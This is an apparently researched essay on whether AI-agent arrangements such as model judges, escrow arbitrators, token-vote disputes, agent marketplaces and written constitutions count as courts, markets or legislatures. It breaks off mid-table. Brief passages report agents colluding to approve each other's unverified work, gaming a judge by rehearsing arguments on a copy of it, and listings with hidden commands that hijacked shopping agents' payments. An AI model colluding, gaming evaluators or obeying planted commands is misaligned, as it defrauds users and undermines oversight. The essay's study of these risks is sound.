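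The agents may also be keeping to the limit out of habit. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's unverified work often kept doing so after the reward stopped, but not after they lost their memories. The price service should therefore add some new agents when it stops applying the penalty. If the old agents still send 20 requests and the new ones send 30, the limit depends on what the old agents remember, and it may not last once the shops replace them.

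## Can AI agents have courts?

Swapping the logs between disputes can show whether the price service's judge uses the evidence. But a court depends as much on the judge's relationship to the two sides and on what happens after the ruling, so a laboratory isn't a court even if it uses evidence well. The AI agent systems now called courts range from a model that assigns scores to a network that controls real money.

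### What a court does besides giving answers

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argues in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that courts differ from other ways of settling things in how the people affected take part. People vote in elections and bargain over contracts, but in adjudication they present proofs and reasoned arguments to somebody whose job includes listening to them. A judge at a livestock fair ought to be impartial, but may ignore a farmer who wants to argue for his cow. Fuller therefore doesn't count livestock judges or baseball umpires as adjudicators.

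Arguing before a judge also requires a standard to argue from. Someone who claims a right to something, rather than just asking for it, is relying on a rule that others can examine. The judge must then be able to defend the decision on general grounds, whereas a farmer's trade of potatoes for onions only has to suit both sides.

In *Appeal* (1980), the political scientist Martin Shapiro notes that appeals are expensive, but almost all regimes fund them, including regimes with little respect for individual rights. Appeals correct mistakes, keep lower courts consistent, and give the people at the top some control over what happens below.

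These accounts suggest a working definition of a court as a third party, independent of both sides, that hears evidence and reasons, applies rules that existed before the dispute, and issues a reviewable decision that changes the parties' rights. Human courts don't fully meet this definition, so it would be unfair to require AI agents to meet it fully. According to the Office of Justice Programs' abstract of his book on courts, Shapiro holds that courts are part of the political regime, often create their own norms, and mix judging with mediation.

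Fuller's account covers boards of arbitration as well as courts. The two differ mainly in where their authority comes from. An arbitrator can normally bind only people who agreed to arbitration, while a court can rule against somebody who never agreed to its authority. A grader, like the livestock judge, doesn't have to give anybody a hearing.

### Models that grade other models

The most common AI "judge" is a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and to select training data. The judges' accuracy depends heavily on the material. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the preferred one was known. The three averaged 92% on RewardBench, a general benchmark, but only 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons.

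Some errors by AI judges would be serious in a two-sided dispute, such as a verdict that depends on which side is presented first. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged answers from all four, though no model judged its own text. Showing the same two answers in the opposite order reversed the verdict in 55% of cases. A court could hear every case in both orders and call it a tie if the winner changes, but it would still need a rule about which side has the burden of proof, because it can't leave a dispute tied.

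The same experiment measured whether judges favour answers from their own model family. The Qwen judge supported Qwen answers by 16 percentage points more than other answers, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and the other judges also tended to support them. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, and found that answers received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from their own family's judge than from the other three. Familiarity is the most likely explanation, since text from their own family was about twice as predictable to judges, word for word, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

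Those models are fairly old, and not every model has the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025), an earlier comparison, found that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

Results from newer models are more hopeful. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 and then scored one another's choices. The ingredients were already written, so no judge could recognise a writing style. The researchers excluded two judges whose scores barely varied, with at least 81% of their ratings on every measure falling on two adjacent scores. After adjusting for the quality of the choices, they found that the remaining judges did not favour their own.

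The preference returned when the choices were labelled. The judges gave an average of about 4.9 out of 7 to choices labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 to those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. A dispute procedure should therefore hide which model each side uses. That may not be enough, because agents in a dispute submit written arguments, and the familiarity that Awuni and colleagues measured comes from the text itself.

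Even a perfectly fair grader would be more like Fuller's livestock judge than a court. The developer whose model loses a comparison has no right to argue, and the verdict changes only a score or a set of training data.

### Debate before a judge

AI judging looks more like a trial when two models argue before a third decides. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes AgentsCourt, a simulation in which models play the prosecution, the defence and the judge. The paper suggests checking a contract summary the same way, with one agent arguing that the summary omits important clauses, another defending it, and a judge model deciding. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) reports that a system of deliberating agents improved predictions of legal judgments.

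A judge that hears objections has more information to consider, but debate can't correct bad evidence. In Han's clue experiments, an error that several reports repeated survived the debate. Debate also doesn't provide the kind of participation Fuller had in mind. A defence lawyer acts for a defendant who will bear the result, whereas the operator of a debate assigns both roles, and usually neither debater has a stake in the outcome.

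*Law in Silico* (2025) goes further by simulating a society in which agents sue one another. Its judge applies a written legal code, names the law it relied on and calculates compensation and penalties. The case file has a field for the plaintiff's account, but no separate field for the defendant's reply. Adding one would be easy, and Fuller would value it more than a better-written judgment.

### Why more judges may not help

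Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4% of cases. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Real panels fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when the judges always err together. A panel of k judges then carries about as much information as this number of independent ones:

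k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The table applies that correlation to judges who are right 70% of the time.

| Judges | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if errors are identical | Equivalent independent votes at ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70% | 1.7 |
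| 5 | 83.7% | 70% | 2.0 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 70% | 2.2 |
| 1,500 | over 99.9% | 70% | 2.6 |

Kohli's nine models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The panel matched the majority of 100 human readers 72.0% of the time, and the best single model did so 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Cleverer ways of combining the models' votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The human readers disagreed on many of the pairs, so some of the models' "errors" are readings that a reasonable person might share.

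More capable judges can be even more likely to make the same errors. The errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On the safety comparisons, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71%. A majority vote of three independent judges with the same average would have been right about 80% of the time.

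Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between these leading models and smaller open ones. Adding five weaker judges to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's equivalent number of independent votes on RewardBench, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised its accuracy only from 90% to 91.5%. The GPT, Claude and Grok panel was more accurate, at 93.3%. A designer therefore has to balance the judges' independence against their competence, and unanimity among similar models is weaker evidence than unanimity among equally competent but more independent ones.

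### When the judge and a party share a model

Whenever models judge models, independence is the weakest point. A language model has no financial stake in a ruling, and a careful operator can keep either party from writing the judge's instructions. But if one party's agent runs on the same model as the judge, the two are likely to misunderstand the same things.

Suppose the price service's limit is 20 requests "in any minute". One shop's agent takes this to mean each minute on the clock, so it sends 20 requests at 12:00:50 and another 20 at 12:01:05. A judge that uses the same model may read the rule the same way and clear the agent, even though nobody has bribed the judge and both logs are accurate. A rival whose agent runs on a different model and reads the rule more strictly then gets fewer answers.

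If the shop's owner knows which model will judge the case, the shop's agent can also try a hundred versions of its argument on a private copy of that model and submit the one that wins most often. Human lawyers study their judges, but they can't test arguments on a copy of them.

Choosing a judge from a company that supplies neither party should reduce favouritism and make accidental rehearsal less likely. It does less to prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

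### Rulings that move money

When a job goes wrong, a marketplace has to decide who gets paid, so its rulings have consequences that a grader's scores lack. Marketplaces usually handle this with escrow, in which a neutral party holds the payment until the work is done. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), two agents negotiate a job, sign the terms and lock the fee in escrow. Every later step must refer to the signed agreement, and an evaluator or arbiter decides whether the worker gets the fee. Because the agreement sets the rule before any dispute, the fairness of the procedure depends mostly on who the evaluator or arbiter is.

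Some designs have no arbiter. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a smart contract, a program on a shared digital ledger, that releases payment when it receives a cryptographic proof that a computation is complete. The paper calls this contract "the judge and the executioner", which becomes "an automatic payment" under McDermott's renaming test. Automatic payment works well for a computation, but such a proof can't show whether a translation was good enough to pay for.

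Agents also use legal terms for systems they propose. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a Moltbook post announcing "the first complete legal system for autonomous AI agents". The system consisted of an escrow program, arbitrators who put down deposits and could split a payment, and a set of spending limits. This amounts to a proposal for an arbitration service rather than a complete legal system.

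People already use a procedure of this kind to decide who gets large sums of money. On Polymarket, where users bet on real events, someone proposes the outcome and puts down a bond. The proposal stands unless another person challenges it in time. If the dispute continues, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the outcome. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 disputed events and $972 million of trading in disputed markets. One market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket and trousers, the voters decided "No", and traders complained that a few large holders had too much power. UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation.

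Wen and colleagues then asked five models to decide 259 finished disputes. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final result in 89.6% of them, and the weakest model in 71.4%. This shows that models can often predict the vote, but not that their decisions are right, particularly where the vote was controversial. The researchers also relied on instructions to keep the models from using later information, so some news of the outcomes may have influenced the decisions.

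Kleros, another blockchain service, draws human jurors at random. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial in which users submitted pictures of dogs to a list and could win a reward by getting a picture that clearly showed a cat accepted. One user succeeded in adding a picture of a white cat in the snow. Kleros refused to pay, arguing that the cat wasn't clear enough, and the jurors agreed. Both sides had a case to make and the jurors had a written standard to interpret, so the process was much closer to Fuller's adjudication than a score is. But Kleros was a party to a dispute that its own system decided.

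The most ambitious project for agents is GenLayer, which calls itself a "decentralized digital court". For each dispute, the network picks five validators at random, each of which consults a language model of its choice and votes. The losing party can appeal to a new group of 11, according to *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*. Unchained's *How GenLayer is building a court system for disputes between AI agents* puts the largest panel at 1,500. Random selection makes bribery harder, and the appeal is a real institutional feature. But if the validators' errors overlap as much as those of Kohli's judges, going from five validators to 1,500 adds the equivalent of less than one independent vote. If most validators choose the same popular model, it adds even less.

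In July 2026, GenLayer's foundation and its partners launched Internet Court, a shared standard for agents' deals, escrow and disputes (The Sociable, *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes*, 2026). COIN360 found no legal jurisdiction behind it and no confirmed court-like authority, so its power comes from the parties' agreement and the money they have locked up.

A court's ruling can have more effect if other traders act on it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on a theory by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, in which a court's central job is to announce which conduct deserves punishment. The announcement works when ordinary members of the group respond to it, for example by refusing to deal with a merchant who broke a contract. They are more likely to respond if the rulings are clear, stable and neutral. Agents could enforce a court's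 rulings this way without police, provided that a banned agent can't return under another name.

### Separate branches of government

Other proposals try to secure independence by dividing power. *Agoran* (2025), a design for a marketplace in mobile-network capacity, has legislative, executive and judicial branches. The judicial branch is a language model that compares each negotiating message with examples of abuse and collusion. It warns the sender of a borderline message and automatically fines the sender of a bad one, which temporarily reduces that sender's influence. Nobody brings a complaint, and the paper describes no hearing before the fine, so this branch resembles content moderation with penalties more than a court.

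Ruan objects to agents that plan a task, carry it out and then evaluate their own work, and proposes a blockchain design that gives these jobs to separate branches. The adjudication branch checks the results before anyone can release them or take an irreversible step, and refers serious problems to a "Judicial DAO". The routine checks are a form of inspection, since they don't require a dispute. Inspection is often more useful than a trial because it can prevent the harm. But if all three branches run on one model, their judgement isn't independent, and they may all miss the same fault.

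The table sorts the candidates by what their decisions change and what they lack.

| Candidate | What a decision changes | Main thing missing | Closest human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge model or panel | A score, ranking or training set | Parties with a right to be heard | Grader |
| Debate before a judge model | Usually an answer | Debaters who represent the people affected | Grader |
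| Agoran's judicial branch | An agent's influence | A hearing | Moderator |
| Ruan's adjudication branch | Whether a result goes out | A record of real disputes | Inspector |
| Payment on cryptographic proof | Who gets the money | Anyone to judge an unforeseen case | Automatic payment |
| Escrow with an arbiter | Who gets the fee | A guarantee that the arbiter is independent | Arbitrator |
| UMA's token vote | Which bets pay out | A guarantee that voters have no stake | Arbitrator |
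| Kleros | Who gets the deposits | Independence when Kleros is a party | Arbitrator |
| GenLayer and Internet Court | Who gets the locked funds | Legal authority, and judges with separate errors | Arbitrator with appeals |

Kleros and GenLayer come closest to courts, because in both a third party applies a standard to a dispute between two sides and reaches an enforceable result, but neither can bind anyone who hasn't joined.

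### What a narrow arbitrator is good for

Most disputes between agents don't need a court. Suppose agents do jobs for $2 each and one job in a hundred ends in a dispute. An arbitrator that is right only 70% of the time awards an average of 60 cents per dispute to the wrong party, or 0.6 cents per job. Hiring a lawyer to reduce those errors would cost more than it saved. Quick, cheap decisions also let strangers trade without having to trust each other.

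This defence works while the stakes are small, both sides know the terms and the arbitrator controls only the money in escrow. It also depends on the arbitrator's mistakes affecting everyone equally. If they regularly favour agents built on one model, even a small error rate will put owners who use other models at a disadvantage, and those owners will notice and switch to the favoured model.

### What appeal to a human adds

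A human reviewer is likely to make different mistakes. On the sentences where nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, Kohli's figure for human readers was 5.8. People are fallible too, and the two trained annotators whom Awuni and colleagues retained agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. But an appeal is still useful if the second judge may notice what the first one missed.

How much the human can notice depends on the kind of appeal. Shapiro describes appeals ranging from a completely new trial to a review of legal questions alone. A person who reads only the judge model's summary will accept the model's account of the facts. Someone who sees both logs and hears from the shop can discover that "in any minute" has two meanings and ask the service to rewrite the rule.

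Shapiro's history also gives a reason for caution about appeals. In imperial China, appeals in capital cases went to the capital, where the courts apparently never reversed a verdict and only adjusted the penalty. The emperor's representative then granted mercy in a way that seemed random to the prisoners. The procedure associated the emperor with kindness and local officials with executions. A platform has a similar appeals process if its support staff can refund a fee but can't declare a ruling wrong. If the platform is a party to the dispute, the human who hears the appeal should work for somebody else.

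Some problems are unsuitable for any judge, human or artificial. Fuller calls them polycentric and compares them to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand shifts the tension everywhere. Two sides can argue about whether one agent sent 30 requests, but not about how to divide the price service's whole capacity among hundreds of shops, because every award changes what is left for the others and what they would ask for. Fuller thinks the only suitable methods for such problems are a manager's decision or contracts among the parties.

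## When is trade between AI agents a market?

Fuller's argument leaves two ways to divide the price service's capacity among competing shops: a manager can decide, or the shops can contract with one another. Suppose the service gives each of three shops 20 request slots a minute and lets the shops resell them. One shop is running a sale and would pay up to 5 cents for each extra slot, while a quieter shop would lose only 2 cents for each slot it gave up. If the quieter shop sells the busy one ten slots at 3 cents each, the busy shop gains 20 cents and the quieter shop gains 10, and nobody has to judge whose need is greater.

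Of the institutions people find among AI agents, markets are the most plausible counterparts of human ones. A programmer can write down all the rules of trade, including who may make an offer and when an offer becomes a sale. An experimenter who knows what a slot is worth to each shop can also calculate the largest possible gain, which is 30 cents a minute here, and measure how much of it the agents achieve. Courts have no comparable measure, because people who agree on all the facts of a case can still disagree about the right ruling.

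### Exchange and internal bookkeeping

If one company owned all three shops, the same slots could move at the same price, but the company would only be paying itself. Auctions can still be useful inside one company's software, because bids quickly identify the agent best placed to do a task. But the company can give the task to another agent without owing the winning bidder anything.

Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, propose two conditions, either of which is enough to make an arrangement economic:

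- Reciprocal transfer of claims: separate parties hold claims of their own, and each party's claims change only in return for something from the other.
- Binding settlement: a ledger records what the parties owe in a common unit, the balances limit what they can do, and a change in a balance creates, settles or moves a claim.

A points score fails the second condition. Suppose a company gives each of its agents 100 points a day to bid for tasks. Nobody owes anybody anything because of these points, even though they look much like money: they have a common unit and a record, and an agent that runs out can't bid. The company could therefore reset every balance at noon without breaking a promise. If the shops bought credits from the price service, however, a reset would cancel answers that the service owed them.

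Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is an unusually clear example of the difference. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told the company's AI model, Claude, what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then bargained over Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of this marketplace at once, but only run A was real. An agreement to sell a snowboard in run A gave one person a claim to the snowboard and another a claim to the money, which Anthropic settled by adjusting a $100 gift card. The same agreement in run D, which used the same model and instructions, gave nobody a claim to anything. The participants didn't know which run was real until they had filled in a survey about all four, so someone reading the agents' messages would have struggled to tell too.

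Gurney and Morstatter cautiously call an arrangement that meets neither of the two conditions "unresolved" rather than non-economic. An arrangement can meet both without being a market, as a single loan between neighbours could. A market also needs some choice of trading partners, so that a buyer who dislikes one offer can look for another.

### Five trading rules

Most experiments on agent markets use imaginary goods and money, so they can test trading rules but not whether anyone would honour a sale. Chupilkin's study of artificial institutions is the clearest of these tests. In it, four buyers value one unit of a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent can trade once per period and knows only its own value or cost and what happened in earlier periods.

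A trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, whatever the price. The largest total comes from the three keenest buyers trading with the three cheapest sellers:

(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 70 + 45 + 5 = 120

A fourth trade would lose 35, because the last buyer values the good at 50 and the last seller's cost is 85. At any price between 65 and 70, exactly three buyers and three sellers can trade without a loss, so economists would expect a competitive market to settle there.

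Chupilkin kept these numbers fixed and changed only the trading rules. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each played ten markets of five periods under each set of rules. Efficiency is the share of the possible 120 that the agents achieved.

| Trading rule | How a sale happens | Average efficiency | Buyers' share of the gains | Best and worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
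| Call market | All submit sealed prices, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | Under half | Gemini 100%, Claude 64% |
| Continuous double auction | Agents take turns to accept an offer, post one or pass | 71.5% | Under half | GPT-5 89%, Gemini 35% |
| Posted offers | Sellers set prices, and each buyer picks one or passes | 66.5% | 83.7% | GPT-5 75%, Claude 55% |
| Posted bids | Buyers set prices, and each seller picks one or passes | 66.2% | 14.3% | GPT-5 86%, Claude 51% |
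| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs each name one price, and trade if the prices overlap | 56.4% | About half | Gemini 81%, Claude 33% |

All five arrangements are markets in ordinary speech, so a shop owner who hears only that the agents "trade in a market" can't tell whether buyers will get 14% or 84% of the gains. Setting the price was a disadvantage. Sellers who posted offers asked for so little that buyers took most of the gains, and buyers who posted bids offered so much that sellers did. Posted prices also led to only about 1.5 trades per period instead of three, because each seller had a single unit and only one buyer could get it when several chose the same cheap offer.

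Bilateral bargaining did worst partly because of the pairing. If the buyer who values the good at 100 meets the seller whose cost is 85, they can gain only 15 between them. Averaged over all possible pairings, agents that made every profitable deal would gain 101.25 of the possible 120, or 84%. About 16 percentage points of the loss therefore come from the pairing, and the other 28 from pairs that could have traded but didn't. Gemini's 81% was close to the best that pairing allows. Although bilateral bargaining did worst, its prices were nearer to the 65–70 range than those under any other rule, so sensible prices are weak evidence that a market works well.

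The models' ranking depends on the rule too. Gemini captured all of the possible gains in the call market but only 35% of them in the continuous double auction, where Claude captured 81%. A company that tested its agent in a call market would learn little about how the agent would do when it must decide whether to accept an offer or wait. The experiment used only one set of values and costs and tested models from 2025, so the exact percentages won't carry over to other markets.

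### Where people still did better

Most stock exchanges use a rule called the continuous double auction. It lets traders who know only their own values reach the competitive price without anyone calculating it. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people can do this after a few rounds. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from the spring of 2026. The eleven buyers' values and the eleven sellers' costs were between $0.75 and $3.25, and the competitive price was $2.00. The table shows how far prices typically differed from $2.00, as a percentage of that price, averaged over ten runs for each model.

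| Traders | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

The agents mostly improved on the standing offer by a single cent, which protects their profit but is slow. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, the two sides need 100 one-cent steps to meet. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap had almost closed, and many were still waiting when the round ended after 300 turns. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might produce more trades, but a market that takes longer to reach the right price is less useful in the meantime. People hardly need a rule against such small steps because they get impatient, but an exchange for agents could require steps of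 at least five cents, which would close the same gap in 20 steps.

When prices approach the competitive level slowly, high prices are also weaker evidence of collusion, because agents that never colluded might charge them too.

### Applicants, employers and schools

Some markets have no prices and instead use each side's preferences to decide who goes where, as when junior doctors are matched to hospitals or pupils to schools. Economists call an outcome stable if no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Under the best-known method, deferred acceptance, every applicant applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until every applicant has either been kept or has nowhere left to apply. The result is stable if the applicants rank employers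 honestly, and no applicant can gain by lying.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared free negotiation with five matching mechanisms. Each trial had five applicants and five employers, schools or nurseries. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of method, setting, set of preferences and model (GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash). Deferred acceptance produced a stable outcome in at least 86% of trials in every combination. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, the best combination reached only 60%. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better, and in three combinations they reached stable outcomes in 99% or 100% of trials, but their success depended heavily on the set of preferences.

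The agents also followed the theory more closely than people do. Under deferred acceptance, 95% of them reported their true preferences in the two sets of preferences that allow a direct comparison with an earlier experiment, where about 55% of people did. Under the "Boston" method, where early acceptances are final and lying can help, agents often lied and often gained from it. Their honesty therefore depended on the rules rather than on a general habit of telling the truth. However, under the top trading cycles method, where lying never helps, Gemini agents were honest only 70% to 90% of the time in most combinations.

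The names used in the prompts affected outcomes less than the rules did, but they still had some effect. Outcomes were efficient in 60% of trials when the prompts described a job market and in 67% when they described high schools or nurseries, although the formal problem was the same. Hoshino and colleagues also let every agent know everyone's preferences. Real participants rarely have that information, and real applicants would first have to find the employers.

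### When agents have to search

Finding a partner was the hard part in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a larger simulation by Microsoft researchers. Up to 100 customer agents ordered from up to 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. An order had value only if it included everything the customer asked for. If a customer wanted tacos and parking and valued the complete order at $20, buying it for $8 gained them $12, but paying $8 at a restaurant without parking lost them $8.

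When each agent received a list of the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total benefit. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered the total benefit further, by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

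Agents also accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never chose the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices. Some businesses in the simulation cheated by adding fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden commands often diverted all payments by GPT-4o and two small open models.

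The simulation had many buyers, many sellers and free entry to every conversation, conditions that normally produce competition. But much of the competition was over speed, because the buyers didn't compare offers. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

Such problems also occur when agents trade real goods for real owners. The agents in Project Deal made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants rated the deals as fair. But in two of the four runs, Anthropic secretly gave some people Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. The median price was $12, and for the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People rated the fairness of both models' deals almost identically (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale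 where 4 is fair), so those with the weaker agent had no reason to ask for a better one.

### What a market needs from outside

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that voluntary trade presupposes property, contract and agency law. Most of this was already in place for Project Deal. The participants owned the things they sold, worked for the company that kept the accounts, and met in person to exchange the goods. A seller who took the money and kept the goods would have had to face the buyer at work.

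Strangers need substitutes for these ties. Property law establishes who owns an item and what a sale transfers. Contract law gives a buyer a remedy if the seller doesn't deliver. Agency law determines when a deal binds the person an agent acts for, which normally depends on whether the agent had actual or apparent authority to make it. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A shop would want to know in advance whether it had to pay for a mistake like that. This is harder to determine if the agent's instructions were as broad as to go and make $1 million, an example from Hadfield and Koh.

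Anthropic's report says that legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". That is too strong if it means that no law applies, because ordinary contract and agency rules still apply to the people involved. The main thing missing is a way to identify who is behind an agent. A company has to register before it can sue or be sued in court, and this makes others more willing to deal with it. Signed agent cards can show which agent sent a message, but a buyer who paid and received nothing also needs to find someone with assets, and no established register connects agents to such people.

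Traders who refuse to deal with known cheats also need records, but longer records aren't always better. A permanent blacklist could exclude an agent for one accidental breach.

Competition needs support too. Agents could strengthen it because they can check many more prices than a person would. But the shops that trade request slots all depend on one price service, and if that service doubles its charges, they can only negotiate over who pays. Reselling the slots helps the shops share the capacity better, but it doesn't give them another supplier.

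### Separate economies for agents

Some researchers would rather keep agent markets partly separate from the human economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside and outside affect each other. Magentic Marketplace and Run A of Project Deal were both designed, but Magentic Marketplace is almost sealed, while Run A was permeable because real belongings changed hands. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without deliberate action, an agent economy will emerge by accident and be highly permeable.

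They worry about this partly because agents can trade much faster than people can intervene. Automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which Hadfield and Koh say wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. One safeguard Tomašev and colleagues discuss is a special currency for agents. Suppose two people's agents are trying to book the same hotel room. The agent whose user cares less gives up the room, receives some of the currency and spends it later on something that matters more to its user. Regulators could supervise or limit the exchange of this currency for ordinary money, which might keep a crash among the agents from spreading.

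The currency also has to be worth something. If nobody could exchange it for a hotel room, computing time or money, an agent that gave up a room in return for it would get nothing for its user. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless. But the links to the outside economy that give the currency its value also let losses spread. Daily limits on exchanging the currency would slow that spread, although they would make it less useful to an honest trader who needs to cash out.

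### Prices when many agents share a model

A market price can summarise what thousands of people know. If umbrellas become scarce, the price rises, and people who don't urgently need one wait, without having to know why it rose. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI buyers' mistakes won't disturb this process if each buyer is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and not biased in one direction. Suppose 1,000 agents each misjudge an umbrella's value by about $2, some too high and some too low. Their average will typically be wrong by only about 6 cents. But shared errors don't cancel out, just as they don't on a panel of judges, so if all 1,000 agents run on a model that overvalues umbrellas by $2, their average will also be $2 too high.

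*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much traders' errors overlap in a prediction market, where traders buy shares in possible answers and each share's price serves as an estimate of that answer's probability. When ten copies of a small Llama model traded on questions with two possible answers, their errors had a correlation of 0.70. By the formula used for judges, ten such traders are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy answering alone (70.2%), and markets of 5 to 40 agents did about equally well.

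Much of the overlap came from preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers that raters prefer. In one family of models with 8 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.56 before this training and 0.80 after it, so the training also makes copies of a model more alike as traders.

The problem is probably less severe in ordinary markets than in the experiment. The experiment's questions were about popular misconceptions, which are likely to mislead many copies of a model at once, and none of the traders had private information. The shops' agents do have private information, such as whether their shop is quiet or running a sale, and their bids for request slots can reveal it even if the agents run on the same model. Human markets also reveal private information imperfectly. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets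 by Page and Siemroth, who found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

A shared model does the most damage where agents have to interpret the same news. If it overreacts to reports of a shortage, every shop's agent will bid too much on the same morning, and the high price will seem to confirm the shortage. Some variety helps. Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation between agents' errors from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. For agents from different model families, the correlation was about 0.40. But in an open market nobody can assign roles or models to other people's agents. Each shop will want the model that bargains best, and if they all choose the same one, the price will carry less information.

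## Can AI agents have constitutions and legislatures that bind them?

Some market rules can't be negotiated in each sale because they work only if they apply to every trader, including those who would have chosen differently. For example, an exchange for AI agents might require bids to rise by at least five cents and limit each agent to 20 price requests a minute. In human societies, legislatures make rules of this kind and constitutions limit how they do it. Researchers now use both words for AI agents, but the "constitution" may be anything from a page of advice to a program that blocks forbidden actions.

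### What people call a constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes the method, Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to correct its own answers. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the corrected ones. The document influences every agent that runs on the model, whoever owns the agent.

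Other researchers use "constitution" to mean text in an agent's prompt. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) defines a constitution as a set of rules in ordinary language, each with a name, some guidance and a priority. For example, a shop's agent might have "send no more than 20 requests a minute" as its top rule and "get as many answers as you can" below it. When the two conflict, the agent should follow the higher one, but nothing outside the agent makes it do so.

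A constitution can also be a set of rules that a separate program enforces. In the "governance graph" of Pierucci and colleagues, a program monitors the agents and applies the penalties set out in the graph. The table compares the three kinds of constitution.

| Kind of constitution | Who can change it | What happens if an agent would do better by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Document used in training | The company that makes the model | The agent's trained habits may or may not hold |
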